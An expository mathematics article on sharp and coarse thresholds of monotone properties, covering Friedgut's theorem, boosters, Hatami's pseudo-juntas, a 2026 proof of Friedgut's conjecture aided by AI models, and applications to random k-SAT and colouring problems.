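These values make the average of r equal to 0 and the average of r² equal to 1. For a set S of edges, let r_S be the product of the numbers r for the edges in S. Let f be 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't. Then f is a sum of multiples of the functions r_S. The coefficient of r_S is the average of f·r_S, and the weight on S is the square of this coefficient. The weights on non-empty sets add up to the variance, μ(1−μ), as before.

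Each S is a set of edges, so it is itself a graph. Relabelling the vertices doesn't change the property, so the coefficient depends only on the shape of S. For example, all triangles have the same coefficient, and so do all copies of K₄.

**Large graphs.** Multiplying each weight by the number of edges in its set and adding the results gives (1−p) times the relative slope, so the total is at most c. The sets with more than k edges therefore have a combined weight below c/k. For c = 1.1, dropping every set with more than 110 edges removes less than 0.01 of weight. Only this step is easy in full generality, and it leaves a finite list of shapes.

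**Rare and common graphs.** Most of those shapes carry almost no weight. This is simple to show for rare shapes. When S has e edges, the average absolute value of r_S is (2√(p(1−p)))^e, and the coefficient can't exceed this. Squaring this bound and multiplying by the number of possible copies shows that the total weight on a shape is at most 4^e times its expected number of copies. A shape that the random graph hardly ever contains can therefore be ignored.

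It is harder to rule out shapes that are too common. The single edge shows why one might expect them to drop out. By symmetry, every edge has the same influence, which is the slope dμ_p(A)/dp divided by N. The coefficient of a single edge is √(p(1−p)) times this influence, so the total weight on all single edges is

(1−p)·(relative slope)²/(pN).

The denominator pN is the expected number of edges, which is about 800,000 for triangles on a million vertices. The relative slope at p_c is about 1.04, so single edges together carry a weight of about 0.0000013, out of a total of 0.25. The weight is tiny because the influence is split among so many edges that the squares of the individual shares add up to very little.

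This calculation doesn't carry over directly to larger shapes. According to Friedgut, the main difficulty in the proof is showing that almost all the weight falls on a short list of balanced graphs, each with an expected number of copies that is neither very small nor very large.

**Counting copies.** Let g be the function left after we discard everything outside the list. All copies of a shape have the same coefficient, so g is a combination of sums of r_S, one for each shape. Each sum depends, up to a small error, only on how many copies of the listed graphs the random graph contains. For triangles, the sum of r_S over all possible triangles, multiplied by p^(3/2), is very nearly the number of triangles in the random graph minus its average.

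**Rounding.** We group the graphs on n vertices by these counts. Within a group, g is nearly constant, while f takes only the values 0 and 1. If f were 1 on half of a group and 0 on the other half, any constant would have a mean squared error of at least 1/4. But g is close to f overall, so in most groups, weighted by probability, f must be almost always 0 or almost always 1. The counts are therefore nearly enough to decide whether A holds.

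Friedgut's last step is to replace "has exactly these counts" with "contains at least one of these graphs". The property is monotone, meaning that adding edges never destroys it. So if nearly all graphs with a certain collection of copies have the property, then graphs with further copies should have it too. Friedgut shows that f behaves consistently across groups in this way, which gives the property B of Theorem 1.1.

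### The triangle's Fourier weights

For triangles, one can work out the whole expansion in the limit of large n. Let M be the number of possible triangles, about n³/6, and let m = M·p³ be the expected number present. The function that is 1 when the graph has no triangle is a product over all possible triangles T, with a factor of 0 if T is present and 1 if it isn't. Apart from terms that vanish as n grows, each factor equals

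1 − p³ − p^(3/2)·r_T.

Multiplying out, the coefficient on a set of j disjoint triangles is p^(3j/2)·e^(−m), up to sign. Its square is p^(3j)·e^(−2m), and there are about M^j/j! such sets. Their total weight is therefore

e^(−2m)·m^j/j!.

The function f for "contains a triangle" is 1 minus this product, so it has the same weights as the product for every j ≥ 1. These weights are e^(−m) times the Poisson probabilities of exactly j triangles. The total weight on all other shapes, including two triangles that share an edge, tends to zero.

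At the critical probability, m is ln 2, or about 0.69. Single triangles then have 69% of the weight on non-empty sets, pairs of disjoint triangles have 24%, triples have 5.6%, and all larger collections together have about 1.1%. Multiplying each weight by 3j, the number of edges in j disjoint triangles, and adding the results gives 3m·e^(−m), the relative slope found earlier by counting pivotal edges.

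All of these shapes are balanced, because a union of disjoint triangles has one edge per vertex and none of its subgraphs has more. The expected number of copies of each, m^j/j!, is also bounded, as the proof requires.

We can carry out the last two steps of the proof as well. Keep only the constant term and the terms for one and two triangles. If X is the number of triangles in the random graph, what remains of f at the critical probability is

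g = 1/2 + (X − m)/2 − ((X − m)² − X)/4.

| Number of triangles, X | Probability | Value of g | Value of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.23 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 1.07 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.42 | 1 |

Rounding g to 1 when it exceeds 1/2 and to 0 otherwise gives the right answer for graphs with up to three triangles and the wrong answer for graphs with four or more, which occur about 0.6% of the time. The rounded function describes the property of having one, two or three triangles, which isn't monotone. The original property is monotone and holds for graphs with one triangle, so it must also hold for graphs with four or more. Correcting for this leaves the property "contains a triangle".

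This argument uses symmetry repeatedly. The weight on single edges is negligible because all edges have equal influence, and g reduces to a count because all copies of a shape have the same coefficient. Hatami notes that various steps of Friedgut's proof rely heavily on such symmetry and do not extend to more general settings. A property that treats its elements unequally could have bounded relative slope and still give every triangle a different coefficient, so counting triangles would no longer determine g.

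## What remains true without symmetry?

For any set of one million of the roughly 500 billion possible edges on a million vertices, the property that at least one edge from the set is present is monotone. Relabelling the vertices doesn't preserve this property, so it isn't a graph property and Friedgut's 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. Its critical probability is about 0.69 millionths, and its threshold is coarse because any one edge from the set is enough to satisfy it.

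Two steps of Friedgut's proof fail here. At p_c this graph has about 350,000 edges, so if all edges had equal influence, single edges would carry a total Fourier weight of about 0.0000003. But the chosen edges have all the influence, and they carry a weight of 0.17 out of a total of 0.25. Counting edges doesn't work either, because the number of edges barely helps predict whether a chosen one is present.

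The conclusion of the theorem still holds for this property, since its witnesses are as small as possible. Friedgut conjectured in 1999 that the conclusion holds for every monotone property on any finite set. His Conjecture 1.5 is that if a monotone property A has relative slope at most c at density p, then some monotone property B whose witnesses have at most k elements differs from A with probability at most ε. As in the graph theorem, k depends only on c and ε.

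The graph theorem restricts coarse thresholds to rational powers of n, but this restriction doesn't hold without symmetry. If we choose only n/ln n of the possible edges on n vertices, the critical probability for containing at least one chosen edge is about 0.69·ln n/n. This has the same order as the critical probability for connectivity, yet the threshold is coarse. So without symmetry, we can't infer from the location of p_c that a threshold is sharp.

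### Why a few fixed elements are not enough

A simpler conjecture is that a property with bounded relative slope is close to a junta, a function that depends on only a bounded number of fixed elements. Friedgut proved this in 1998 for p bounded away from 0 and 1. At p = 1/2, the number of elements needed is at most exponential in the total influence divided by ε.

The simpler conjecture is false when p tends to zero. Hatami's counterexample is the property that at least one of N elements is present, at p = 1/N. Its probability is close to 1−1/e, or 63%, and its relative slope is close to 1/e, or 0.37.

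Suppose there are a million elements and we may look at 1,000 of them, chosen in advance. About 99.9% of the time, all 1,000 are absent. The property then still has a probability of about 63%, so any guess will be wrong at least 37% of the time. Whenever the property holds, a single element is enough to prove it, but we can't know in advance which one.

Any theorem that covers small p must therefore allow the relevant elements to differ between outcomes. Conjecture 1.5 allows this because B can have any number of witnesses, as long as each is small.

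### Bourgain's boosters

Jean Bourgain proved the first result for all monotone properties, in an appendix to Friedgut's 1999 paper. Bal (2013), in *On Sharp Thresholds of Monotone Properties*, gives the proof in more detail. Suppose that the total influence at p_c is below C. Bal computes it for functions with values +1 and −1, which makes it about four times the relative slope when p is small. Suppose also that p_c is small compared with a quantity that depends only on C. Then there is a δ of the form 2^(−O(C²)) for which at least one of these statements is true:

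- With probability above δ, the random set contains a witness of at most 10C elements.
- There is a set of at most 10C elements that doesn't guarantee the property, but whose presence raises its probability from 1/2 to more than 1/2 + δ.

The property "at least one element is present" satisfies the first statement. The second is needed for properties such as "contains a triangle and has at least log n edges", for which a triangle is a booster but not a witness. Both cases have a booster, because a witness raises the property's probability to 1.

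The proof again uses the Fourier expansion, in which sets of at most 10C elements carry at least nine tenths of the weight. Bourgain shows that, apart from outcomes and elements that contribute little, at most M = 2^(O(C)) elements matter in any one outcome. These elements form fewer than M^(10C) sets of size at most 10C. So the largest squared term is on average at least of order M^(−10C), which gives the C² in the exponent of δ.

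A large term means that fixing some small set of elements, each as present or absent, shifts the probability of the property. When p is small, fixing a few elements as absent changes almost nothing, since they are nearly always absent anyway. The shift must therefore be upward and come from the elements fixed as present, which form the booster.

A booster is much weaker than the approximation in Conjecture 1.5, partly because δ is tiny. For triangles at p_c, C is a little over 4, so δ would be about 1 in 160,000 even if the constant hidden in the O were 1.

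A booster can also be too rare to matter. One example is the triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3, for the property "the graph is connected, or vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle". That triangle raises the probability of the property to 1, but on a million vertices, near the connectivity threshold, it appears with probability of only about 3 in 10¹⁵. The threshold is therefore as sharp as it is for connectivity alone. An approximation with small witnesses has to cover nearly all the cases in which the property holds, and this triangle is present in almost none of them. For a graph property, symmetry helps with this problem, because every copy of a booster is also a booster.

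In *Global hypercontractivity and its applications* (2021), Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues improved Bourgain's δ from 2^(−O(C²)) to e^(−O(C)), the best possible form. The usual hypercontractive inequality, which the Friedgut–Kalai theorem relies on, is too weak when p is small. The property "the first element is present" shows why, because it is rare but depends only on a single element. Keevash and colleagues proved an inequality that remains strong for global functions, meaning those that no small set of elements can affect much. A global property therefore has a large relative slope, so a property with a small relative slope must have a booster.

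Their method also works at densities where the property is still very unlikely. If the relative slope is less than K times the probability of the property, some set of O(K) elements raises that probability to at least e^(−O(K)), however small it was before.

### Hatami's pseudo-juntas

Hatami's 2012 theorem gives an approximation by pseudo-juntas, without requiring symmetry or monotonicity. A pseudo-junta is a function that depends on only a few elements in a typical outcome, though which elements these are can change from one outcome to another. Friedgut (2026) calls the theorem "extremely deep" in *Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]ⁿ via the Junta Theorem*.

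To build a pseudo-junta, we give every set S of elements a rule for whether S is activated, which depends only on which elements of S are present. In any outcome, the inspected elements are those that belong to at least one activated set. A function is a k-pseudo-junta if we can work out its value from the inspected elements and which of them are present, and the average number of inspected elements is at most k.

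For "at least one element is present" at p = 1/N, we can activate each element when it is present, so the inspected elements are exactly the present ones, and there is one on average. For "contains a triangle", we can activate the three edges of a triangle when all three are present. At p_c the random graph has 0.69 triangles on average, so the average number of inspected edges is at most 2.1. An ordinary junta also fits the definition, because the rule can activate the same set every time.

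A k-pseudo-junta has total influence at most 2k in the redrawing convention. If redrawing an element changes the outcome, that element must be among those inspected before or after the redraw. Adding up the probabilities over all elements gives the bound.

Hatami proved an approximate converse. If a property has total influence I, then for every ε there is a k-pseudo-junta that differs from it with probability at most ε, where

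k = exp(10¹⁰·⌈I⌉²/ε²)

and ⌈I⌉ is I rounded up to a whole number. The number of elements doesn't appear in the bound. Hatami also proved a version for elements that can have more than two states, with cubes instead of squares and a larger constant.

Hatami derives the activation rules in the proof from the Fourier expansion, keeping only the terms that are on sets of bounded size and sometimes take a non-negligible value. For a set T, he takes each retained term that involves the whole of T and adds up the probabilities that these terms are large. A pattern of present and absent elements in T activates T if its probability is small enough compared with this sum.

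For triangles, the pattern "this edge is present" has probability p. The edge belongs to about n possible triangles, so the chance that one of them appears is about n·p³. This is smaller than p by a factor of order n, so on a large enough graph a single edge doesn't activate. The pattern "all three edges of this triangle are present" has probability p³, which is the probability that the term for that triangle is large, so the triangle activates.

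When p is at most 1/2, adding an element to a pattern never makes the pattern more likely. So an active T stays active when further elements appear.

For monotone properties, Hatami's theorem leads to a much stronger booster than Bourgain's. If p is at most 1/2 and the property has probability α, there is a set of at most

exp(10¹²·⌈I⌉²/(α²ε²))

elements whose presence raises the probability to at least 1−ε. Bourgain's booster is far smaller, with a size proportional to C, but may raise the probability only slightly.

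The argument for this corollary begins with a pseudo-junta that differs from the property very rarely. There must then be a small set S, and a pattern on S, such that the property has probability at least 1−ε when S has this pattern and contains all the inspected elements. The second condition means that no activated set extends outside S. Since extra elements can only activate more sets, this condition makes outcomes with few elements outside S more likely. The property is monotone, so dropping the condition cannot lower its probability, and neither can making every element of S present.

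Hatami shows that the corollary fails without monotonicity, using the property that the number of present elements is even, again with p = 1/N. That number is approximately Poisson with mean 1, so it is even about 57% of the time. Fixing any bounded set of elements as present or absent leaves the number present among the others approximately Poisson with mean 1. The total is then even with probability about 57% if an even number of the fixed elements are present and about 43% if an odd number are, so fixing elements never raises the probability above about 57%.

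But the property is a 1-pseudo-junta, because it depends only on the elements that are present, and on average there is one. Those elements determine whether the property holds only because we also know that all the others are absent. A witness must guarantee the property whatever else is present, and no small set can guarantee an even total.

Hatami's theorem doesn't prove Friedgut's conjecture because of the same difficulty. The pseudo-junta that approximates a monotone property need not be monotone itself. Its value may depend on certain elements being absent, and then the inspected elements don't give a witness. Hatami wrote that he didn't know how to overcome this without symmetry.

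### The proof of Friedgut's conjecture

Liu and Meng proved the conjecture in September 2026. If p is at most 1/2 and the total influence, in the redrawing convention, is at most K, they obtain a property B whose witnesses have at most

exp(O((K+1)²/ε²))

elements. A relative slope of at most c gives a K of at most 2c.

They begin with Hatami's approximator, which we can call h, and choose it so that it differs from the property A with probability at most ε/4. Two features of Hatami's construction are important for what follows, and both bounds use K rounded up to a whole number. Each activation rule looks at no more than d elements, where d is about 4000K/ε. And if we add up the sizes of all the activated sets, counting an element again each time it appears, the average total is at most

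L = exp(16·10¹⁰·K²/ε²).

The next step is to make h monotone. When the states of all elements but one are fixed, h has two values, one with the remaining element absent and one with it present. These values violate monotonicity only if h is 1 when the element is absent and 0 when it is present. An upward shift repairs the violation by making both values 1, and a downward shift repairs it by making both 0. For each element, Liu and Meng choose the upward shift with probability 1−p and the downward shift with probability p, and apply the same choice to every configuration of the other elements.

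Since A is monotone, its own pair of values can only be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. The table gives the probability that h is wrong before the shift and the average probability that h is wrong after the shift.

| A with the element absent, present | Error before the shift | Average error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1−p | 1−p |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1−p)² + p² |
| 1, 1 | p | p |

The average error never increases. After Liu and Meng have processed every element in turn, the function is monotone whatever the random choices were, and on average it is no further from A than h was.

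But the shifts can increase the number of elements we need to inspect. An upward shift doesn't increase it. Such a shift changes the value only when the element is present, and to compute the new value we need to know what h would be without the element. Removing an element can't activate anything new, so we have already inspected everything we need.

A downward shift changes the value when the element is absent, so we need to know what h would be if we added the element. Adding it may activate sets we haven't inspected. Liu and Meng illustrate the problem with three elements, a₁, a₂ and b, each present with probability 1/2. The target property is that a₁ or a₂ is present, but under the activation rule we can inspect a₁ and a₂ only when b is present. When b is absent, the best guess is that the property holds, which gives an overall error of 1/8. The resulting function isn't monotone, because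 if a₁ and a₂ are both absent, adding b changes the answer from yes to no. A downward shift on b reproduces the target exactly, but we then have to inspect a₁ and a₂ even when b is absent. No monotone function that uses only the original information has an error below 1/4.

The solution is to treat every element with a downward shift as present when applying the activation rules. The rules then activate every set we might need. Each element has a downward shift with probability p, so the rules in effect operate on a random set of density 2p−p², which is less than twice the original density. A rule that checks at most d elements is at most 2^d times as likely to activate its set at this higher density, so the average number of inspected elements is at most 2^d·L.

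The error and the number of inspected elements are now both bounded on average over the random shifts. By an averaging argument, some fixed choice of shifts gives an error of at most ε/2 and an average of at most 2^(d+1)·L inspected elements. We call the resulting monotone function u.

We still need to find the witnesses. If we take any outcome in which u is 1 and remove every element we didn't inspect, the activated sets lose none of their elements, so they stay active. Removing elements can't activate a new set, so the inspected elements and their states are the same as before, and u is still 1. Since u is monotone, the inspected elements that are present guarantee that u is 1, whatever else we add.

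Some of these guarantees may be very large, so Liu and Meng discard any with more than about 4·2^d·L/ε elements. This adds at most ε/2 to the error, by Markov's inequality. The property B of containing at least one of the remaining sets then differs from A with probability at most ε.

When p is greater than 1/2, the conjecture follows from older results. If p is very close to 1, a bounded relative slope forces the probability of A to be close to 0 or 1, so B can be the property that never holds or the one that always holds. Otherwise p is bounded away from both 0 and 1, and Friedgut's 1998 theorem on juntas applies.

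The idea of choosing randomly between the two shifts came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Liu and Meng call this the model's main contribution, and they also used the model to work through the literature and explore possible strategies. With help from a later model, GPT-6 Astra, they revised the text and formalised the proofs of their theorem and of the full conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

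In the same month, Hatami's corollary also led to the proof of another of Friedgut's conjectures. Suppose n independent random numbers between 0 and 1 determine a yes-or-no answer. Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that someone who controls a suitable, vanishingly small share of the numbers can force one of the two answers with probability close to 1. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) that controlling about n/√(log n) of the numbers is enough. Friedgut then suggested to GPT-6 Astra that it try his 1998 theorem instead of Hatami's, and later that it use a technique from his 2004 paper. The model produced a shorter proof, which also shows that controlling order n/log n of the numbers is enough.

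### How large "bounded" is

Liu and Meng's bound on the size of the witnesses doesn't grow with the structure, but it is enormous. For triangles at p_c, the true witnesses have three edges. The total influence is about 2.1, which the proof rounds up to 3. If we allow an error of 10%, the bound is a number with about 63 trillion digits.

Even in the most favourable case, with K at most 1 and ε close to 1, the bound has about 70 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. No witness can contain more elements than the structure does, so B = A satisfies the bound for any structure that could physically exist. The theorem therefore describes what happens in a family of structures as their size tends to infinity, and gives no information about a particular network or formula.

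Liu and Meng leave open how the best possible bound depends on K and ε. The square in their exponent comes from the way Hatami cuts down the Fourier expansion. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani ask whether the techniques in Friedgut's 2026 note could reduce the size of a pseudo-junta to exp(O(I)) for each fixed ε. The rest of Liu and Meng's argument multiplies L by only about 2^d/ε, and d is proportional to K/ε. If L could be reduced similarly without changing d or the other features of the construction, the exponent in the witness bound would become linear in K.

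The number of witnesses is also open, though it generally has to grow with the size of the structure. For example, to approximate "at least one of N elements is present" to within 1% at p = 1/N, B needs at least 97% of the single elements as witnesses. For a graph property, a finite list of shapes describes all the witnesses, however many there are, but without symmetry the witnesses may be small sets with nothing in common. Liu and Meng's proof shows that a suitable collection exists, but it doesn't bound how many sets the collection contains or how much computation finding them would take.

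## How is the theorem used to prove a threshold sharp?

Friedgut's theorem describes coarse thresholds, so mathematicians use it to prove a threshold sharp by contradiction. They suppose the threshold is coarse, in which case the theorem gives them a booster of bounded size, and then show that no such booster could have the required effect.

### The booster argument

Hatami and Molloy (2018), in *Sharp thresholds for constraint satisfaction problems and homomorphisms*, give a convenient version for constraint problems. Each constraint limits the joint values of a few variables, and the property in question is that no assignment of values meets every constraint. If this property has a coarse threshold, there are a fixed set of constraints M and positive constants α and ε such that, for infinitely many sizes n, the following hold at some density p in the window:

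- M appears in the random problem with probability bounded away from 0 and 1.
- Adding a copy of M on randomly chosen variables raises the probability of the property above 1−α.
- Raising the density from p to (1+ε)p leaves that probability below 1−2α.

The last condition comes from the bounded relative slope. It means that M, whose size is fixed, must have a larger effect than adding a number of random constraints that grows with n. To prove the threshold sharp, it is enough to show that adding far fewer random constraints than that has nearly the full effect of M.

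Often a bounded number of random elements is enough, and then a general result completes the proof. In *A Sharp Threshold for k-Colorability*, Achlioptas and Friedgut (1999) showed that adding random edges hardly changes the probability of any monotone graph property if the number added is small compared with the square root of the expected number of edges. The number of edges in a random graph already varies by about that square root. The monotone property whose probability rises fastest at p is "has at least the expected number of edges", and even its probability barely changes when we add a few edges. If the expected number is a million, ten extra random edges change the probability of any monotone property by less than two percentage points.

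### Random k-SAT

In the k-SAT problem, each variable can be true or false. A clause contains k different variables, some of them negated, and requires at least one of the k terms to be true. For example, the clause "x₃ or not x₇ or not x₈" excludes only the assignments in which x₃ is false and x₇ and x₈ are both true. A formula is a collection of clauses, and is satisfiable if some assignment meets all of them. In the random version, each of the possible k-variable clauses on n variables is included independently with probability p. Unsatisfiability is monotone, because adding clauses can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable.

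The density is usually described by the ratio c of clauses to variables. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 1−2^(−k), so the expected number of satisfying assignments is about 2ⁿ·(1−2^(−k))^(cn). For k = 3, this tends to zero once c exceeds 5.19, so the formula is then almost certainly unsatisfiable. At low enough ratios it is almost certainly satisfiable. The critical ratio therefore stays between two positive constants, and p_c is of order n^(−(k−1)). Since this is a rational power of n, we can't tell from the threshold's location whether it is sharp, although we could for connectivity.

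**Small contradictions.** Suppose the threshold is coarse, and let M be the booster. We first check that M can't be unsatisfiable by itself. If every group of clauses in a formula mentions at least as many variables as it has clauses, Hall's marriage theorem lets us assign each clause a variable of its own. We can then set that variable to make the clause true, so the formula is satisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula must therefore contain a group with more clauses than variables. (A minimal unsatisfiable formula is itself such a group.)

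Such a group almost never appears if its size is bounded. There are about n^v ways to place a group of s clauses with v variables, and each is present with probability p^s, so the expected number of copies is of order n^(v−(k−1)s). When v is at most s−1, the exponent is at most −1−(k−2)s, and the expected number tends to zero. For example, the eight possible clauses on three variables cannot all be satisfied at once. In a random 3-SAT formula with a million variables and 4.27 clauses per variable, the expected number of such sets is about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵.

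M appears with probability bounded away from zero, so it must be satisfiable. But this doesn't prove that the threshold is sharp, because a satisfiable M might still conflict with almost every random formula.

We choose an assignment that satisfies M. Instead of adding M on r random variables, we can require those variables to take the values in this assignment. This is at least as restrictive, so it also raises the probability of a contradiction above 1−α. The random model is symmetric between a variable and its negation, so we may assume that all r required values are "true".

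Hold the formula and all but one of the r requirements fixed, and let u be the fraction of variables that are false in every assignment that satisfies them. Requiring a random variable to be true then causes a contradiction with probability u. A random clause causes a contradiction if all k of its variables are in this fraction and none is negated, which has a probability of about (u/2)^k. If k = 3 and u is 10%, that is one clause in 8,000, so 80,000 random clauses are almost certain to cause a contradiction.

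Pick a small number η. If u is at least η, a batch of

ln(1/η)·(2/η)^k

random clauses causes a contradiction with probability at least about 1−η. If u is below η, the requirement had little effect anyway. In either case, replacing the requirement with a batch of clauses lowers the probability of a contradiction by at most about η. We can replace all r requirements in this way, one after another. With η = α/(2r), the total loss is about α/2, so the random clauses by themselves raise the probability of a contradiction above 1−2α.

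The number of clauses in these batches doesn't depend on n, but raising the density by a factor of 1+ε adds a number of clauses proportional to n. For large n, this is more than the batches contain, so the higher density must also bring the probability above 1−2α. This contradicts the last condition on the booster, so the threshold is sharp.

For k = 3 and η = 1%, a single batch has about 37 million clauses. Near the threshold, that is several times the number of clauses in a formula with a million variables, but less than 0.001% of the number in a formula with a trillion variables.

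### Convergence of the critical ratio

This argument compares different densities at the same n, so it gives a critical ratio c(n) for each n but doesn't relate the ratios for different n. Friedgut's theorem doesn't rule out a critical ratio for 3-SAT of 4.1 for even n and 4.2 for odd n. The conjecture that c(n) converges to a constant was open for decades.

Ding, Sly and Sun (2022), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved the conjecture for all sufficiently large k and showed that the limit equals a value predicted by statistical physics. Friedgut and Bourgain's methods had given a threshold window of order n/log log n clauses. Carenini (2026), in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT*, narrowed it first to order n/log n and then to order n^(1/2+1/k). Emmanuel Abbe and Andrea Montanari had already shown that a window this narrow implies convergence, so Carenini's result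 settled the conjecture for every k ≥ 3. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI published a different proof produced by an internal model, and Gamarnik (2026) rewrote that proof for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

OpenAI's proof relies on frozen variables, which have the same value in every satisfying assignment. If a satisfiable formula has f frozen variables, adding a random clause makes it unsatisfiable with probability (f/2n)^k. The proof first shows that, averaged over the relevant range of densities, the expected number of frozen variables is at most of order n^(1/k). The method resembles the replacement above, except that about 2n^(1/k) random k-clauses replace one clause of k−1 variables. If we add clauses one at a time, the bound on f implies that the number of clauses at which the formula becomes unsatisfiable has a standard deviation of at most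 order n^(1/2+1/k).

The next step compares formulas of different sizes. If we divide the variables into two groups and replace each clause with a random clause confined to one group, the new clause is at least as likely to cause a contradiction, because x^k is convex. So a formula on all n₁+n₂ variables is at least as likely to be satisfiable as two separate formulas, on n₁ and n₂ variables, are to both be satisfiable. Apart from a small error, c(n₁+n₂) is therefore no lower than the smaller of c(n₁) and c(n₂). A similar comparison shows that c(n+1) can't be much below c(n). So once the critical ratio reaches some value, it never again falls far below it, and since it is bounded, it converges.

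Neither proof uses Friedgut's theorem, and both imply that the threshold is sharp, but neither gives the value of the limit. For 3-SAT, statistical physics predicts a limit of about 4.267. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) gives an upper bound just above this prediction, and an earlier proof gives a lower bound of 3.52.

### Colourings, matchings and progressions

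Achlioptas and Friedgut's proof that the q-colourability threshold is sharp for q ≥ 3 uses the booster argument. At a density of order 1/n, a balanced graph H that appears with probability bounded away from zero has at most one edge per vertex. A graph that isn't q-colourable contains a subgraph in which every vertex has at least q neighbours. Since q ≥ 3, that subgraph has at least 1.5 edges per vertex. The booster H is balanced, so it can't contain such a subgraph and must be q-colourable.

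Once H is coloured, each edge joining it to the rest of the graph rules out one colour for one outside vertex, and there are only a bounded number of these edges. If ruling out red for a random vertex makes a colouring impossible with probability u, then a fraction u of the vertices are red in every colouring. A random edge joins two of these vertices with probability about u², and then no colouring is possible. So a bounded number of random edges can prevent a colouring nearly as well as H can, which contradicts the result about adding a few edges.

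The smallest number of colours needed for G(n,d/n) is therefore nearly certain for all but a vanishing fraction of densities d in any fixed range. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (Zakharov, 2026) reports that it is still unknown for general q whether the critical value of d converges.

For perfect matchings in hypergraphs, knowing the location of the threshold is enough to prove it sharp. Suppose n, the number of vertices, is divisible by 3 and each set of three vertices is an edge with probability p. A perfect matching is a collection of disjoint edges that covers every vertex. Anders Johansson, Jeff Kahn and Van Vu showed in 2008 that p_c is of order ln n/n². This isn't within constant factors of any rational power of n, so the hypergraph version of Friedgut's theorem implies the threshold is sharp. Kahn later proved that, if edges arrive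 one at a time, a perfect matching almost always appears as soon as every vertex is in some edge, which puts p_c close to 2·ln n/n².

Sharpness is harder to prove for Ramsey properties, such as the property that every colouring of a graph's edges with two colours produces a triangle of a single colour. Vojtěch Rödl and Andrzej Ruciński showed that the critical probability for this property is of order n^(−1/2), a rational power, so one has to rule out boosters directly. The complete graph on six vertices has the property, but it has 15 edges, so the expected number of copies at this density is of order n^(6−7.5), which tends to zero. In a proof that fills a 2006 monograph, Friedgut, Rödl, Ruciński and Prasad Tetali also excluded satisfiable boosters, which are small graphs that can be coloured without such a triangle but prevent a suitable colouring of the whole graph.

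The analogous question for van der Waerden's theorem is when a random subset of the integers modulo n has the property that every colouring of it with two colours contains k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. For k = 3, any nine evenly spaced numbers in the subset guarantee this property, but at the critical density, which is of order n^(−1/2), the expected number of such sets of nine is of order n^(−2.5), which tends to zero. Friedgut, Hiệp Hàn, Yury Person and Mathias Schacht proved in 2016 that the threshold is sharp for every k ≥ 3. They combined the booster criterion with the container method, which groups the possible colourings into a manageable number of families. Later work extended both results to any number of colours, and the Ramsey result to all complete graphs and cycles with at least three vertices.

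A sharp threshold can also strengthen another proof. In *Property B for random non-uniform hypergraphs*, Ryn and Kozik (2026) asked whether the vertices of a random hypergraph with edges of several sizes can be coloured red and blue so that no edge has only one colour. They gave each edge of size k a weight of 2^(−k), because larger edges are less likely to have a single colour. If the total weight per vertex exceeds (ln 2)/2, about 0.35, such a colouring almost never exists. If it is below this by a fixed margin and all edges are large enough, a variance calculation shows only that the probability of such a colouring stays above some positive constant.

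Sharpness raises this probability to nearly 1. If a colouring exists with probability at least 1%, say, the density is at most slightly above the critical one, so a colouring almost always exists at any density lower by a fixed percentage. Ryn and Kozik proved sharpness by treating each edge as a constraint on K variables, where K is the size of the largest edge. For a smaller edge, the constraint ignores the extra variables. This puts the problem within Hatami and Molloy's framework. Ryn and Kozik had abandoned a similar approach early on, then returned to it after an AI-assisted review of their draft.

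Zakharov has since adapted OpenAI's argument to prove that the critical density converges when all edges have the same size k ≥ 3. Swapping red and blue turns any valid colouring into another, so no vertex is frozen. Zakharov instead groups vertices whose colours relative to each other are the same in every valid colouring.

### Where a booster exists

The argument for colouring fails with two colours, because a triangle has one edge per vertex but isn't 2-colourable. More generally, a graph is 2-colourable unless it contains an odd cycle. Adding the Poisson means c^k/(2k) for cycles in G(n,c/n) over all odd lengths k from 3 upwards gives, for c below 1,

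probability that G(n,c/n) is not 2-colourable → 1 − e^(c/2)·((1−c)/(1+c))^(1/4).

The probability that the graph contains an odd cycle is 10% near c = 0.74, 25% at 0.9 and 50% near 0.983, and it approaches 100% as c approaches 1. The window is about a quarter as wide as p_c, however large the graph is. Odd cycles can be arbitrarily long, but at c = 0.9 one with more than 21 edges appears less than 1% of the time, so the property "contains an odd cycle of at most 21 edges" is a good approximation to "contains an odd cycle" at that value of c.

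Istrate's *Coarse and Sharp Thresholds of Boolean Constraint Satisfaction Problems* establishes exactly when the threshold is coarse for constraints on true-or-false variables. It covers problems in which every type of constraint is equally likely, except those that setting every variable to true, or every variable to false, always satisfies. The threshold is coarse if some type of constraint forces the value of one variable or forces two variables to differ, and sharp otherwise.

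Suppose there are two types of constraint on pairs of variables. One requires its first variable to be true and ignores the second, and the other forbids its two variables from both being true. With n variables and m random constraints of each type, a contradiction occurs exactly when constraints of the first type require both variables of some "not both" constraint to be true. The expected number of these contradictions is about m³/n², so the chance of at least one is about 1−exp(−m³/n²). For a million variables, this is 12% at m = 5,000 and 63% at m = 10,000. Each contradiction involves three constraints, and the curve has the same shape as the one for triangles.

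If variables have two possible values and each constraint forces a pair of them to differ, an odd cycle of constraints is contradictory, as in 2-colouring. Short cycles can also cause contradictions when variables have more than two values. *The satisfiability threshold and solution space of random uniquely extendable constraint satisfaction* (2025) considers constraints in which the values of all but one variable determine the last. When each constraint has two variables, following the constraints around a cycle may require the starting variable to have a different value from the one it began with, and the threshold isn't sharp.

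When the number of constraints is proportional to n, the booster in Hatami and Molloy's criterion contains exactly one cycle. This suggests that the threshold is sharp if every set of constraints with a single cycle is satisfiable. Hatami and Molloy show that this rule fails in general, but it does hold for some classes of problems. Istrate's result confirms it for true-or-false variables. Hatami and Molloy prove it for problems with d possible values in which each constraint forbids t random combinations of values for k variables, provided t is less than d^(k−1).

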